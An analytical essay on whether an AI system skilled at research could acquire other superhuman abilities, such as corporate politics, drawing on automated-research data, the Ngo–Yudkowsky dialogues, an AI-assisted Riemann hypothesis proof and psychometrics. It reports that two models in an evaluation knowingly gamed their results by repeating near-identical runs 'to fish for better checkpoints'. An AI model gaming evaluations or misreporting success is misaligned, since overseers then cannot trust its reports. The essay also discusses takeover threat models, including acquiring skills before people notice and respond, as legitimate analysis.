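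A system with one superhuman ability can acquire another only if the system, or whoever controls it, wants the missing skill. It must also keep running, with access to chips, data and people, until the work is done. If its makers shut it down in the sixth month of a nine-month project, the two abilities will have stayed separate for as long as it mattered. It therefore matters whether the system can acquire the skill before people notice and respond.

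Faster research shortens only part of the time it takes to use one ability to acquire another. If a project needs eight months of research and four months of waiting for people to react, doubling the speed of research cuts the total from twelve months to eight. Making research ten times faster cuts it to just under five, and no increase in speed can bring it below four. Help Net Security reports a similar concern within AI research, where tasks that are difficult to automate could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' time.

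### How much AI research can AI do?

Acquiring any new superhuman skill requires AI research, so the current state of automated research is the best available evidence on Bostrom's claim. AI research itself involves many skills. The research group Epoch AI divides it into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and scores each task from 0 to 5 for how far present AI automates it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives success rates for coding agents working on their own inside the company. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79 per cent for tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent for launching one, and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves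 finished models to users.

To acquire a missing skill, a model needs environments in which to train and be tested, so agents' success rate at building these is the most relevant figure. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), puts it at 29 per cent. If a project required building one environment, launching one run and monitoring it, and success at each step were independent, an agent would complete all three unaided about 8 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably higher because agents can retry after a failure. Even so, agents could do respectably on single tasks and still complete few whole projects.

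The article also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over to agents as the models improved. The rise would overstate the progress if researchers learned to pick tasks that suit agents, and understate it if they began handing over harder ones. The main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, still came mostly from people, although some staff working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed ideas with an agent.

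Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether an agent could carry a whole project from idea to result. In their Epoch AI evaluation, InnovationEval, a model must invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. That technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had been exposed to the paper describing SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

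On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar running times, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, so that even a useless method would eventually get a lucky score. Their working notes show that they knew the repetition would have this effect. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This matters for conversion because a system that tries to build itself a new skill needs accurate reports of whether the attempt worked. If its research agents report success whatever happens, it may rely on a skill it does not have, for example in a boardroom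 fight.

A lack of ideas was not the only problem, because two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did not match the original even though their training data probably included SDPO. Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without identifying it as SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and stopped after several bad results.

InnovationEval has so far used only one human discovery, and a published success is a demanding standard because failed human attempts never became the benchmark. However, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. It also points out that AI research benchmarks cover only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify, so good scores may not carry over to open-ended work.

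### The case for a short wait

The AI Futures Project reads the recent evidence very differently. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

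The forecasters consider two milestones. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" arrives roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. All the forecasters think the first will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development, and they give the second a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. So they consider it quite possible that AI will go from mastering AI research to mastering nearly everything within a year.

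Their methods give a range of dates for the superhuman researcher. A straight-line projection of research taste gives the second half of 2027, and a projection of staff's self-reported productivity gains from AI gives mid-2028. The project's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, has a median of February 2027. These methods measure or model the speed of AI research, but none measures how long a system takes to add a particular skill it lacks. The short gap between the two milestones is therefore a prediction about conversion and can't be used as evidence for it.

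The forecast has also changed quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Even their most aggressive model then gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Assuming no slowdown, he would still be surprised if nobody had come close by the end of 2028.

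METR's estimate and Epoch AI's results are compatible, because an AI assistant that cannot finish a research project alone can still save its human colleagues a great deal of time. Together, the two findings suggest that AI was substantially speeding up the general improvement of AI in late 2026, with people still supplying much of the judgement. This supports the first half of Bostrom's claim, that AI can help make AI more capable, better than it supports the idea of a system doing so alone.

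### Choosing which skill to build

A general improvement may or may not supply the skill that a system is missing. The closest thing to deliberately converting one ability into another is a case reported by The Decoder. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had independently post-trained a smaller model, Luna, to give it specific skills and behaviours. A researcher had given Sol rather vague instructions to find the right training settings, choose suitable chips, start the training and check that it was running properly.

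Sol also reached only 15 per cent in InnovationEval. It could run a training process to produce skills in another model, but it could not invent a training technique to match the human one. If the same pattern holds for stronger systems, they will find it much easier to add a skill when a working training method already exists. Hacking is a good candidate, because an attack either gets into the computer or fails, and a system can practise continuously on copies of real software. AI as Normal Technology notes that many evaluations have found agents making progress on research tasks of this easily checked kind. Corporate politics has no such training method, and a system's first reliable test of the skill might be a dispute that it needs to win.

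## Do all these abilities rest on the same machinery?

If research and politics draw on mostly the same abilities, training a system to excel at AI research would also give it much of the skill it needs for politics. Yudkowsky argued for something close to this in late 2021, in online dialogues with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. Ngo hoped that AIs brilliant at science, including AI safety, could help people a great deal before anyone built an AI capable of taking over the world. Yudkowsky thought that brilliance at science and the ability to take over the world were too closely related for that.

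### Red cars and blue cars

In their first conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI could understand the world better than people do while being much less "agentic", meaning roughly that it would lack large goals and the ability to pursue them over long periods. Yudkowsky replied that people often ask for an AI that does one thing but not another without realising what the two have in common. For example, a system trained to drive red cars superbly could also drive a blue one, even if it had never driven one. Its developers might teach it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the ability.

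Yudkowsky's other example comes from the brain. People have a visual cortex for sight and a cerebellar cortex that helps control movement, but they design cars without a "car design cortex". Evolution could not have prepared them for this, so they must be using abilities that evolved for something else. Yudkowsky thinks people also do mathematics this way, by reusing the reasoning that once helped their ancestors chip hand-axes and deal with other humans.

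He concludes that anyone who doesn't know what two skills share will overestimate how easily one can exist without the other. In a later conversation with Ngo about how scientific discovery works, Yudkowsky compared it to a watch. The minute hand and the second hand share a battery and a timing mechanism, and a few gears account for the difference in speed, but someone who sees only the face might think the hands move for unrelated reasons.

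Yudkowsky asked readers not to call anything in the dialogue his main argument, because he was answering Ngo's particular questions. The argument he made there can be set out like this:

1. People can prove theorems and design cars, although evolution never selected their ancestors for either.
2. They must therefore do these things with machinery that evolved for other tasks, such as making tools and dealing with one another.
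3. The most important part of that machinery is a general ability to search for actions that will bring about a chosen result.
4. Training an AI to be extremely good at something as hard as scientific research will tend to produce the same general ability.
5. An AI with that ability needs only small changes to become very good at other tasks, including gaining power over people.

So an AI that was far better than people at science would be close to being far better than them at gaining power, even if nobody had trained it for that.

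### From people to machines

The evidence from people supports the claims about people well, but its support for claims about AI is much weaker. Evolution could not give humans a brain region for algebra, because their ancestors did no algebra. People therefore have to prove theorems with machinery that evolved for other purposes, whether or not it is the best machinery for the job. A company, by contrast, can train a network on millions of proofs and nothing else. Human mathematicians show that general machinery can do mathematics, but they don't show that mathematics requires it.

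Ngo pointed out two more differences between people and AIs, and Yudkowsky accepted both. The human genome, unlike a neural network, is too small to pass on what parents know, so each child has to learn about the world from scratch, which favours a general ability to learn. Humans also evolved having to keep themselves alive all day, whereas an AI may spend its whole training answering questions.

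Yudkowsky accepts that a narrow genius is possible; his claim is about what methods like today's will produce first. He said that his model of intelligence rules out very little, and that someone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. He also thought it possible that a "shallow" mind could prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, by memorising an enormous number of patterns in proofs and searching very deeply, without ever understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do.

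A claim of that kind needs evidence about training. In another dialogue, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what that evidence might be. Yudkowsky said that the human brain is large but the pattern that makes its behaviour effective is simple, and that simple patterns carry over to new surroundings. He gave the example of creatures that evolved to run around the savannah and ended up going to the Moon. Ngo asked what successful predictions the theory had made in advance. Yudkowsky replied that it makes many correct predictions, such as that people will want some things more than others, but that people already knew these things from common sense. He added that there are only two major examples of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and human beings.

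Ngo considered the lack of new predictions a serious warning sign. He later explained, in an exchange that Shah and Yudkowsky reproduce at the start of their dialogue, that he uses such predictions to tell a precise concept from an evocative metaphor. It is fair to ask for them here, since the car example persuades people partly because they already know that paint doesn't affect steering. But nobody knows whether science and politics are as similar as red and blue cars or only as similar as cars and helicopters, which both have fuel gauges but take very different skills to operate.

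Ngo suggested that ignorance can also mislead in the other direction, because people who don't know how human abilities work will tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes, ears or the separate brain regions behind them would be too quick to assume that any intelligent creature must both see and hear. So not knowing how science and politics work is no reason to think that they are closer than they look. Someone would have to know the mechanism to say which mistake is larger. Yudkowsky believes he knows more about it than he has published. In a comment on Ngo's written statement of his case, he explained that a correct public list of what AI still lacked would help people build it. That may be a good reason not to publish, but it leaves everyone else unable to check the argument.

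Even in people, the shared machinery mostly provides an ability to learn. A car designer can't take out an appendix, though with different training the same person might have become a surgeon. The brain has no region dedicated to car design, which shows that one kind of brain can learn many trades, but each trade still takes years to learn. If AIs are similar, a system that is superhuman at science would learn politics quickly but wouldn't start out skilled at it, though that might be little comfort if learning took only a week.

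### Hanson's many tools

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008 over whether a single AI could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson thinks ability consists of many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, most of them acquired one at a time. In his view, calling something intelligent means it does well on average across many mental tasks, just as calling a country productive sums up the output of thousands of farms and factories. If he is right, no single discovery will improve everything at once, and there is no particular reason to expect an AI that gets better at chemistry to get better at persuasion.

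Yudkowsky used the missing car-design cortex as an argument against Hanson at the time. In 2021 he told Ngo that events had gone even further against Hanson than Yudkowsky himself had predicted, citing GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He said Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many domains, with little carrying over between them. GPT-3 covered more domains than Yudkowsky had expected, with a simpler design. Ngo also thought GPT-3 was evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's. But he counted it as some evidence against Yudkowsky's view that reasoning and the pursuit of goals are closely linked, because GPT-3 could do several reasoning tasks with very little agency.

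Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had made a mistake of his own in the 2008 debate. He had concentrated on AIs that improve themselves, and had overlooked that Hanson's case could fail sooner if more computing power was enough to make systems more general. Developers then used far more computing power, and the systems did become more general.

GPT-3's breadth is less decisive than either man suggested. It learned from text on almost every subject, so it could have picked up thousands of separate tools in one long training run. Hanson would then be wrong about how a system has to acquire its abilities, but right that they consist of many separate tools. Yudkowsky himself described GPT-3 as a vast number of memorised shallow patterns, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to a single engine behind all its abilities.

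### Systems that do one thing

Ngo's strongest historical evidence is that AI has repeatedly solved grand challenges with much less generality than people expected. The algorithm that mastered chess, once seen as the height of human reasoning, is almost useless for anything else. Go needed a more flexible way of learning, but the resulting systems still can't do anything except play. Ngo says the same of the video games StarCraft and Dota, and of predicting how proteins fold. In 2021 he expected the trend to continue until after AI became superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other office jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

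Yudkowsky replied that these tasks turned out to need less thought than people had supposed. He believes that AlphaGo probably did think more deeply than Deep Blue, but by a smaller margin than many had expected. Observers have also underestimated the difficulty of driving, which looked like an ideal task for machine learning until the last 0.1 per cent of road conditions proved very hard to handle.

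If the only way to find out that a task is shallow is to see an AI do it early, this reply lets Yudkowsky classify every early success as shallow, so none can count against his view. He came close to saying so himself when he remarked that the tasks that need surprisingly little thought are the ones AI will master surprisingly soon. To avoid circular reasoning, he has to name some deep tasks in advance, and he did. His example was designing nanotechnology, meaning machines built from individual molecules.

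Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed what such a designer would have to do. It would have to drop assumptions behind its earlier answers, invent new ways of representing the problem, work out which questions to ask, and plan how to answer them. The territory would be unfamiliar, and simulating a billion practice examples would be impractical. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does only a very small part of that work. Yudkowsky said that it lacks the necessary concepts and the machinery to invent or use them. He asked why a system that had all of that would fail to notice that the world contains people.

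Ngo found this fairly persuasive. It made him more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would bring a sudden jump in ability, but it also made him expect general intelligence to arrive later, leaving more time to use narrow systems first. The AlphaFold example also limits what his history can prove, because folding proteins is one step in one branch of technology research, and chess is one game. No narrow system has ever mastered an area as broad as the domains on Bostrom's list.

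### Science before power

Ngo also makes an argument that doesn't depend on narrow systems. Evolution optimised human brains heavily for gaining status and power in a group but barely for science, so human abilities are a poor guide to how hard each would be to build into an AI. He concludes that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky accepted that there was some literal truth in this, but thought Ngo would overestimate how far an AI's scientific ability could get ahead of its ability to take over.

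Chimpanzees don't do science, which suggests to Yudkowsky that they lack some core of general intelligence that humans have. Ngo doubts that the underlying algorithms changed much, since human and chimpanzee brains are very similar and the two species split recently. He attributes the difference to a range of small adaptations and to culture, which let each generation build on the last. On his account, chimpanzees have a good deal of general intelligence, but it was never directed at science. AIs learn from human culture from the start, so they have already had most of the benefit of culture.

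Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, objected in a comment that predicting the world and influencing it might have much more in common than surviving among chimpanzees has with doing science. If so, chimpanzees are the wrong comparison for an AI that understands the world and might go on to act in it.

Carl Shulman, another participant, described how abilities could rise together without any deep insight. Making slightly fewer errors can greatly improve performance on any task that needs a long chain of correct steps. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete the task in about 37 per cent of attempts, while one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time will complete it in about 90 per cent. Shulman listed programming, engineering, management, strategy and persuasion as areas where this could matter. A general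 gain in reliability would look from the outside like a gain in some core intelligence, and would matter to a forecaster in much the same way.

Ngo also thought that a system's understanding could advance further than its agency. He imagined a system trained on scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might be very good at finding patterns in the data but lose track of what it was doing if left running for a month, because nobody had trained it to remember things for that long. Yudkowsky answered that systems can handle longer spans than they were trained on. As he recalled it, the language model Transformer-XL was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold increase, and would have been only a little surprised by a hundredfold one.

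Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed more deeply about whether agency comes in degrees. Ngo thought a system could have a little of the ability to plan its effects on the world, enough for science but far less than a chief executive needs. Yudkowsky said that the amount mattered less than the machinery needed to produce any at all. He compared this to asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine, which is hardly easier than asking for millions because the difficulty lies in making the first. Science needs hypotheses about the real world and experiments that can tell them apart, and designing an experiment is already a form of planning. But he accepted that a system that only analysed data from a particle collider others had built and run would be less dangerous than one that did its own experiments.

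In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Ngo again emphasized time, proposing to rate AIs by how long human experts would need to match them. A "one-hour AGI" would beat most experts at most mental tasks if the experts had an hour for each. OpenAI's research agents fit this view because they succeeded less often on longer tasks, although that weakness was shrinking quickly during 2026.

### Services instead of one agent

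In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler offers a different way to separate ability from agency. He argues that people could have superhuman ability in every domain without building a single general agent. They would instead use many AI services, each doing a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and then stopping. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep spreading to new tasks. AI research would speed up as AI did more of it, without any one system having to rewrite itself.

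In Drexler's model, all the abilities on Bostrom's list could become superhuman together, but they don't have to belong to a single mind with goals of its own. Similarly, a hospital can provide surgery, accounting and catering without employing anyone who does all three.

Ngo made a similar suggestion on a smaller scale in the dialogues. He expected people to find clever ways of combining narrow systems, for example by training one to produce training data for another. Yudkowsky objected that this fails on the problems that matter most. If there is too little data to train an AI to design molecular machines, there is also too little to train an AI to generate realistic data about them. Drexler's services would face the same shortage. They could gather more data by running real experiments, as human laboratories do, but someone or something would have to decide which experiments were worth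 running, and making those decisions is much of the work Yudkowsky calls deep.

So far, the AI industry only half fits Drexler's model. Customers mostly give AI limited jobs, but the same few general models do many of those jobs. A translation service, for example, may run on a network that could also write software or look for security flaws, even though customers only ask it to translate.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

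A few predictions from the 2021 dialogues can now be checked. Ngo predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly", though he thought it would need new techniques. Yudkowsky also thought mathematics was shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go. When Ngo wrote that AI would become superhuman at proving theorems while still far from general, Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine" with something proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, but not with the idea of such a system designing nanomachinery, which he called a different order of problem.

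On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community and the maintainers of its mathematical library certified the proof as correct the next day.

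Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Unlike AlphaGo, Claude is a general language model. In describing an earlier partial result on the same problem, Anthropic said that Claude had offered to write up its findings as a paper and had recommended that a human number theorist check them. Claude then worked with a staff member to turn the result into Lean code. Other Claude models had already found thousands of security flaws.

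The mathematician Alpöge also did part of the work. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he built on a 1969 argument in which Sergei Stepanov settled an analogous question in an easier setting. One step of Stepanov's argument borrows from calculus and fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that step with a series of transformations, and Claude determined how many the proof needed. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps near the end and admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out. The proof is therefore stronger evidence that Claude has superhuman skill at carrying an argument through than that it could have chosen the approach alone.

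The proof does little to settle the dispute. Ngo was right that theorem-proving would become superhuman early, but Yudkowsky had accepted that it might.

The system's breadth is more informative. Ngo had described a mind that understood mathematics more deeply than people do, but perhaps nothing else, or only some other sciences. Yudkowsky's shallow prover was also a specialist, trained by playing against itself. Claude, the system that succeeded, could also write essays and software. This could be evidence of shared machinery, or it could be a result of Claude's training, which included text and tasks from many fields. Only a system trained on mathematics alone could show whether mathematical skill brings other skills with it.

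Ngo had also qualified his position soon after the dialogues. When Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised the debate, Ngo asked him to change the term "narrow AI" because he meant any system without world-destroying levels of intelligence and agency, including a general system that only answers questions. He noted that humans have general intelligence, yet no single human can destroy the world. On that reading, a broad system that is superhuman at mathematics and has not taken over the world fits what he expected. Shah expects shallow rules of thumb to gradually become less shallow, and he thinks Yudkowsky expects a sharper change at some point.

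Yudkowsky did make one claim that was easier to prove wrong. Ngo argued that AIs without much general intelligence would soon do science better than people at the tenth percentile of human intelligence. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if such AIs then stopped in the narrow gap between those people and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected that they would get stuck before reaching even the tenth percentile. By 2026, AI systems were contributing new results to mathematics, which very few people ever do. Yudkowsky must therefore say either that these systems have a good deal of general intelligence or that research mathematics does not count as science. If he says they have general intelligence, he should expect them to become dangerous in other domains before long.

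A comment in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, from about the same period, went further, putting good programming and good theorem-proving "a hair's breadth away from full AGI", meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. AI systems were doing both well by late 2026, yet OpenAI's agents still failed at many short research tasks. The comment will look perceptive if those agents become fully general within a year or so, but it will be hard to defend if that takes five years.

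### Whether the proof needed new ideas

The proof would count against Yudkowsky's ranking of tasks if it contained new concepts, because he listed inventing concepts among the things nanotechnology would need. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that a proof would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, which quotes Tao, says the proof is too long and rough to tell yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

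In October, OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians saw as a stepping stone. They found many familiar ideas in the proof. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said that people had toyed with much of it but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put it together. A system with a very wide memory and a very deep search would succeed in roughly this way, by combining known ideas. Keating's first impression of the November proof was that it was completely different. If he is right, mathematics was deeper than Yudkowsky and Ngo thought, and AI was able to do it despite that depth.

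Forecasts of when the Riemann Hypothesis would be proved are a reason to be careful with any ranking of this kind. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* records that Tao had suggested 2050 only 35 days before the proof was announced, and that forecasters on the site Metaculus still expected it around 2035. If experts can be wrong by decades about a task in their own field, Yudkowsky and Ngo may be just as wrong about how much thought it takes to design a molecular machine or win a political fight.

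Yudkowsky was alarmed. He called the hypothesis the mathematical result that people had most clearly named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium at 15 per cent enrichment, which is not weapons-grade but shows that the production line works. He wrote that the methods behind the proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI.

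This claim is narrower than the one about red and blue cars. In 2021 he argued that skill at one task comes with most of the skill needed for others, whereas in 2026 he was talking about a training method that developers can apply to one testable task after another. They would still have to train models on each task, and skills that are hard to test, such as corporate politics, might lag behind. *Understanding AI* describes a possible outcome in which models solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

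Designing nanotechnology is still the clearest test that Yudkowsky named, but both men would expect it to come after mathematics, so that order alone won't show who is right. They disagree about how long an AI can be brilliant at science while remaining harmless at everything else. On a related question, Yudkowsky mostly expected fewer than five years to pass between AIs with roughly human general abilities and AIs that could destroy the world if given more computing power. He did not say how to recognise the start of that period.

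## Is intelligence a single quantity?

If science and politics draw on the same machinery, people who are good at one should tend to be good at the other. Psychologists have collected such evidence since 1904, when Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's results in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling notes apart by pitch. He calculated a correlation for each pair, which is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. All fifteen correlations were positive. Classics and French correlated at 0.83, and even mathematics and music, which seem to have much less in common, correlated at 0.51.

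Other researchers have since found this pattern, called the positive manifold, in almost every collection of mental tests. People with large vocabularies, for example, tend to be better than average at mental arithmetic, remembering strings of digits and arranging blocks to match a design.

Spearman explained the pattern with a single general factor, which he called *g*. A test's "loading" is its correlation with g. If g is all that two tests have in common, multiplying their loadings gives the correlation between them. This calculation comes close to reproducing the whole table from one loading per subject. For example, classics had a loading of 0.96 and French 0.88, which predicts a correlation of 0.84, almost exactly what Spearman observed. For mathematics (0.75) and music (0.65), the prediction is a little under 0.49, and the observed correlation was 0.51.

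In later data, tests of similar skills correlated more strongly than g alone predicts. Most psychologists now use a hierarchy, with g at the top and broad abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability, below it. According to *Genetics and intelligence differences*, g accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in scores when people of widely differing ability take a varied set of tests. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a range of 40 to 60 per cent. g therefore leaves roughly half of the variation in scores unexplained.

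The choice of tests matters little when measuring g. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a 2021 review, reports that if a large group takes two different sets of varied tests, the two g scores correlate highly. The review also describes the cause of the correlations as a mystery.

### Three explanations for the same scores

A stock market index summarises how companies are doing but doesn't make any of them do well, whereas a rise in temperature makes every thermometer in a room rise. Spearman thought g was a common cause, like temperature, and suggested that it was a kind of mental energy. Later researchers have proposed brain size, the brain's processing speed, and working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that a century of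 research has not produced agreement on what the common cause is.

Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman's, showed that the correlations could arise without a common cause. He proposed that the mind contains a very large number of small, independent processes, and that each test uses some of them. Suppose there are 100 equally important processes and each test uses 50 at random. Any two tests will share about 25 processes, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. A dozen tests would probably have no process in common.

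The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that brain damage sometimes destroys one very specific ability, whereas Thomson's theory predicts broader harm. They also noted that scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks are obviously similar. In 2017 van der Maas and colleagues were not sure that these findings were robust.

A newer explanation is mutualism, the idea that abilities help one another to grow. A child with a better short-term memory can develop better strategies for solving problems, and better strategies let the child use that memory more efficiently. In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, described this with an equation adapted from those that biologists use for species living in the same ecosystem:

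dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's level in ability i, and aᵢ sets how fast it grows. The first term slows growth as the ability approaches Kᵢ, a limit set by resources such as the size of the brain system involved. The second term adds up the help from all the other abilities, where Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps ability i.

They used the equation to simulate 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each. When the limits on the abilities were independent and no ability helped another, the final scores were uncorrelated. When the limits correlated at 0.5, as they might if a common cause set them all, the scores also correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor accounted for the pattern. The researchers then made the limits independent again and let each ability help the others a little, with M set at 0.05. The scores again correlated at close to 0.5, and a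 single factor accounted for the pattern.

Solving the equation for the point where growth stops shows why. Each ability ends up proportional to its own limit plus one fifth of the sum of all sixteen limits. That sum is the same for all of a person's abilities, so it raises or lowers them together. But the sum isn't a single underlying cause. One person's may be high because of an exceptional memory, and another's because of a gift for language.

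The common-cause and mutualism models can be impossible to tell apart from test scores alone. Van der Maas and colleagues note that the two models predict exactly the same correlations in the simplest case, where every ability helps every other equally and every test has the same loading on g. Thomson's theory can produce those correlations too, as the example with 100 processes shows. We would expect a positive manifold if very different skills share machinery, as Yudkowsky claims, but also if sixteen separate abilities helped one another during childhood. The existence of g therefore can't settle his dispute with Ngo.

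Testing the same people more than once can help show whether abilities strengthen one another, as mutualism holds. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about 18 months apart. People who began with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and people who began with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than a common cause, but the study covered only two abilities and compared three theories that did not include Thomson's. The psychologist Gilles Gignac has argued against mutualism on the grounds that g is stable from the age of three, when abilities have had little time to strengthen one another. Van der Maas and Kan reply that Gignac's main premise is wrong.

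### Chess players and chess lessons

Chess players score about half a standard deviation (7 or 8 IQ points) higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability. That could be because chess makes people cleverer or because cleverer people take up chess. To find out, Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled experiments in which children learned chess or music or trained their working memory. They were looking for "far transfer", an improvement in something only loosely related to the training, such as better mathematics after chess lessons.

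Across all the experiments, chess lessons raised scores by 0.34 standard deviations, music by 0.16 and working-memory training by 0.12. But most of the benefit disappeared in the better experiments, where the comparison group also had a new activity. In the weaker ones, the comparison group did nothing special, so the trained children may have improved because they were excited by a new activity or expected it to help. The effect of music was 0.25 in the weaker experiments and 0.03 in the better ones, and the effect of working-memory training was 0.18 in the weaker and 0.05 in the better. Only one chess experiment gave the comparison group a new activity, and the effect there was 0.10.

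The evidence for near transfer, where the new task closely resembles the trained one, was much stronger. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations, even when the comparison group was given a different activity.

In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), Sala, Aksayli and colleagues combined fourteen earlier analyses covering 21,968 children and adults. They added video games and games that involve physical exercise. In *Cognitive training*, Gobet and Sala report the results after counting only the better experiments and correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. The estimated far transfer was between −0.03 and 0.02 standard deviations for every kind of training.

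Researchers still dispute whether music lessons improve other abilities. *Near and far transfer*, a reanalysis of data that Sala and Gobet published in 2020, found that the lessons had a statistically significant effect. According to the paper, Sala and Gobet excluded near-transfer results for the children who learned music but kept them for the comparison groups, which would hide a real benefit.

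Sala and Gobet attribute the general failure to what people learn when they practise. A chess expert, for example, learns to recognise tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces, which don't appear in mathematics exams. On this view, skills transfer between two tasks only to the extent that the tasks share elements. Most of the programmes were fairly short, so they provide weaker evidence about the effects of many years of education.

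People who are good at chess therefore tend to do well on other tests of ability, but teaching someone chess does little or nothing for their general ability. In the terms used earlier, chess skill and general ability do not vary independently, but they are separable by training.

Weak transfer fits all three explanations of g. If there is a common cause, chess lessons may leave it unchanged. In Thomson's theory, the lessons may teach facts about chess without improving the small processes that other tests use. Mutualism predicts weak transfer directly. In the simulation with sixteen abilities, raising one ability's limit by one point would raise that ability by 1.14 points and each of the others by only 0.19, even though scores across the population correlate at about 0.5.

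### Being good with people

Agent-4, the AI in *AI 2027*, may be superb at research and poor at corporate politics. Many people have similarly uneven abilities. In *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, Bryan and Mayer (2021) combined 87 studies with 24,627 participants and divided the tests by subject. "Thing-centred" tests involve numbers, shapes and abstract patterns, while "people-centred" tests involve understanding emotions, personalities and social situations.

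After correction for the unreliability of the tests, thing-centred abilities correlated with one another at 0.74 and people-centred abilities with one another at 0.43. The average correlation between a thing-centred ability and a people-centred one was 0.29. At that correlation, we would expect someone at the 98th percentile for thing-centred ability to be at about the 72nd percentile for people-centred ability.

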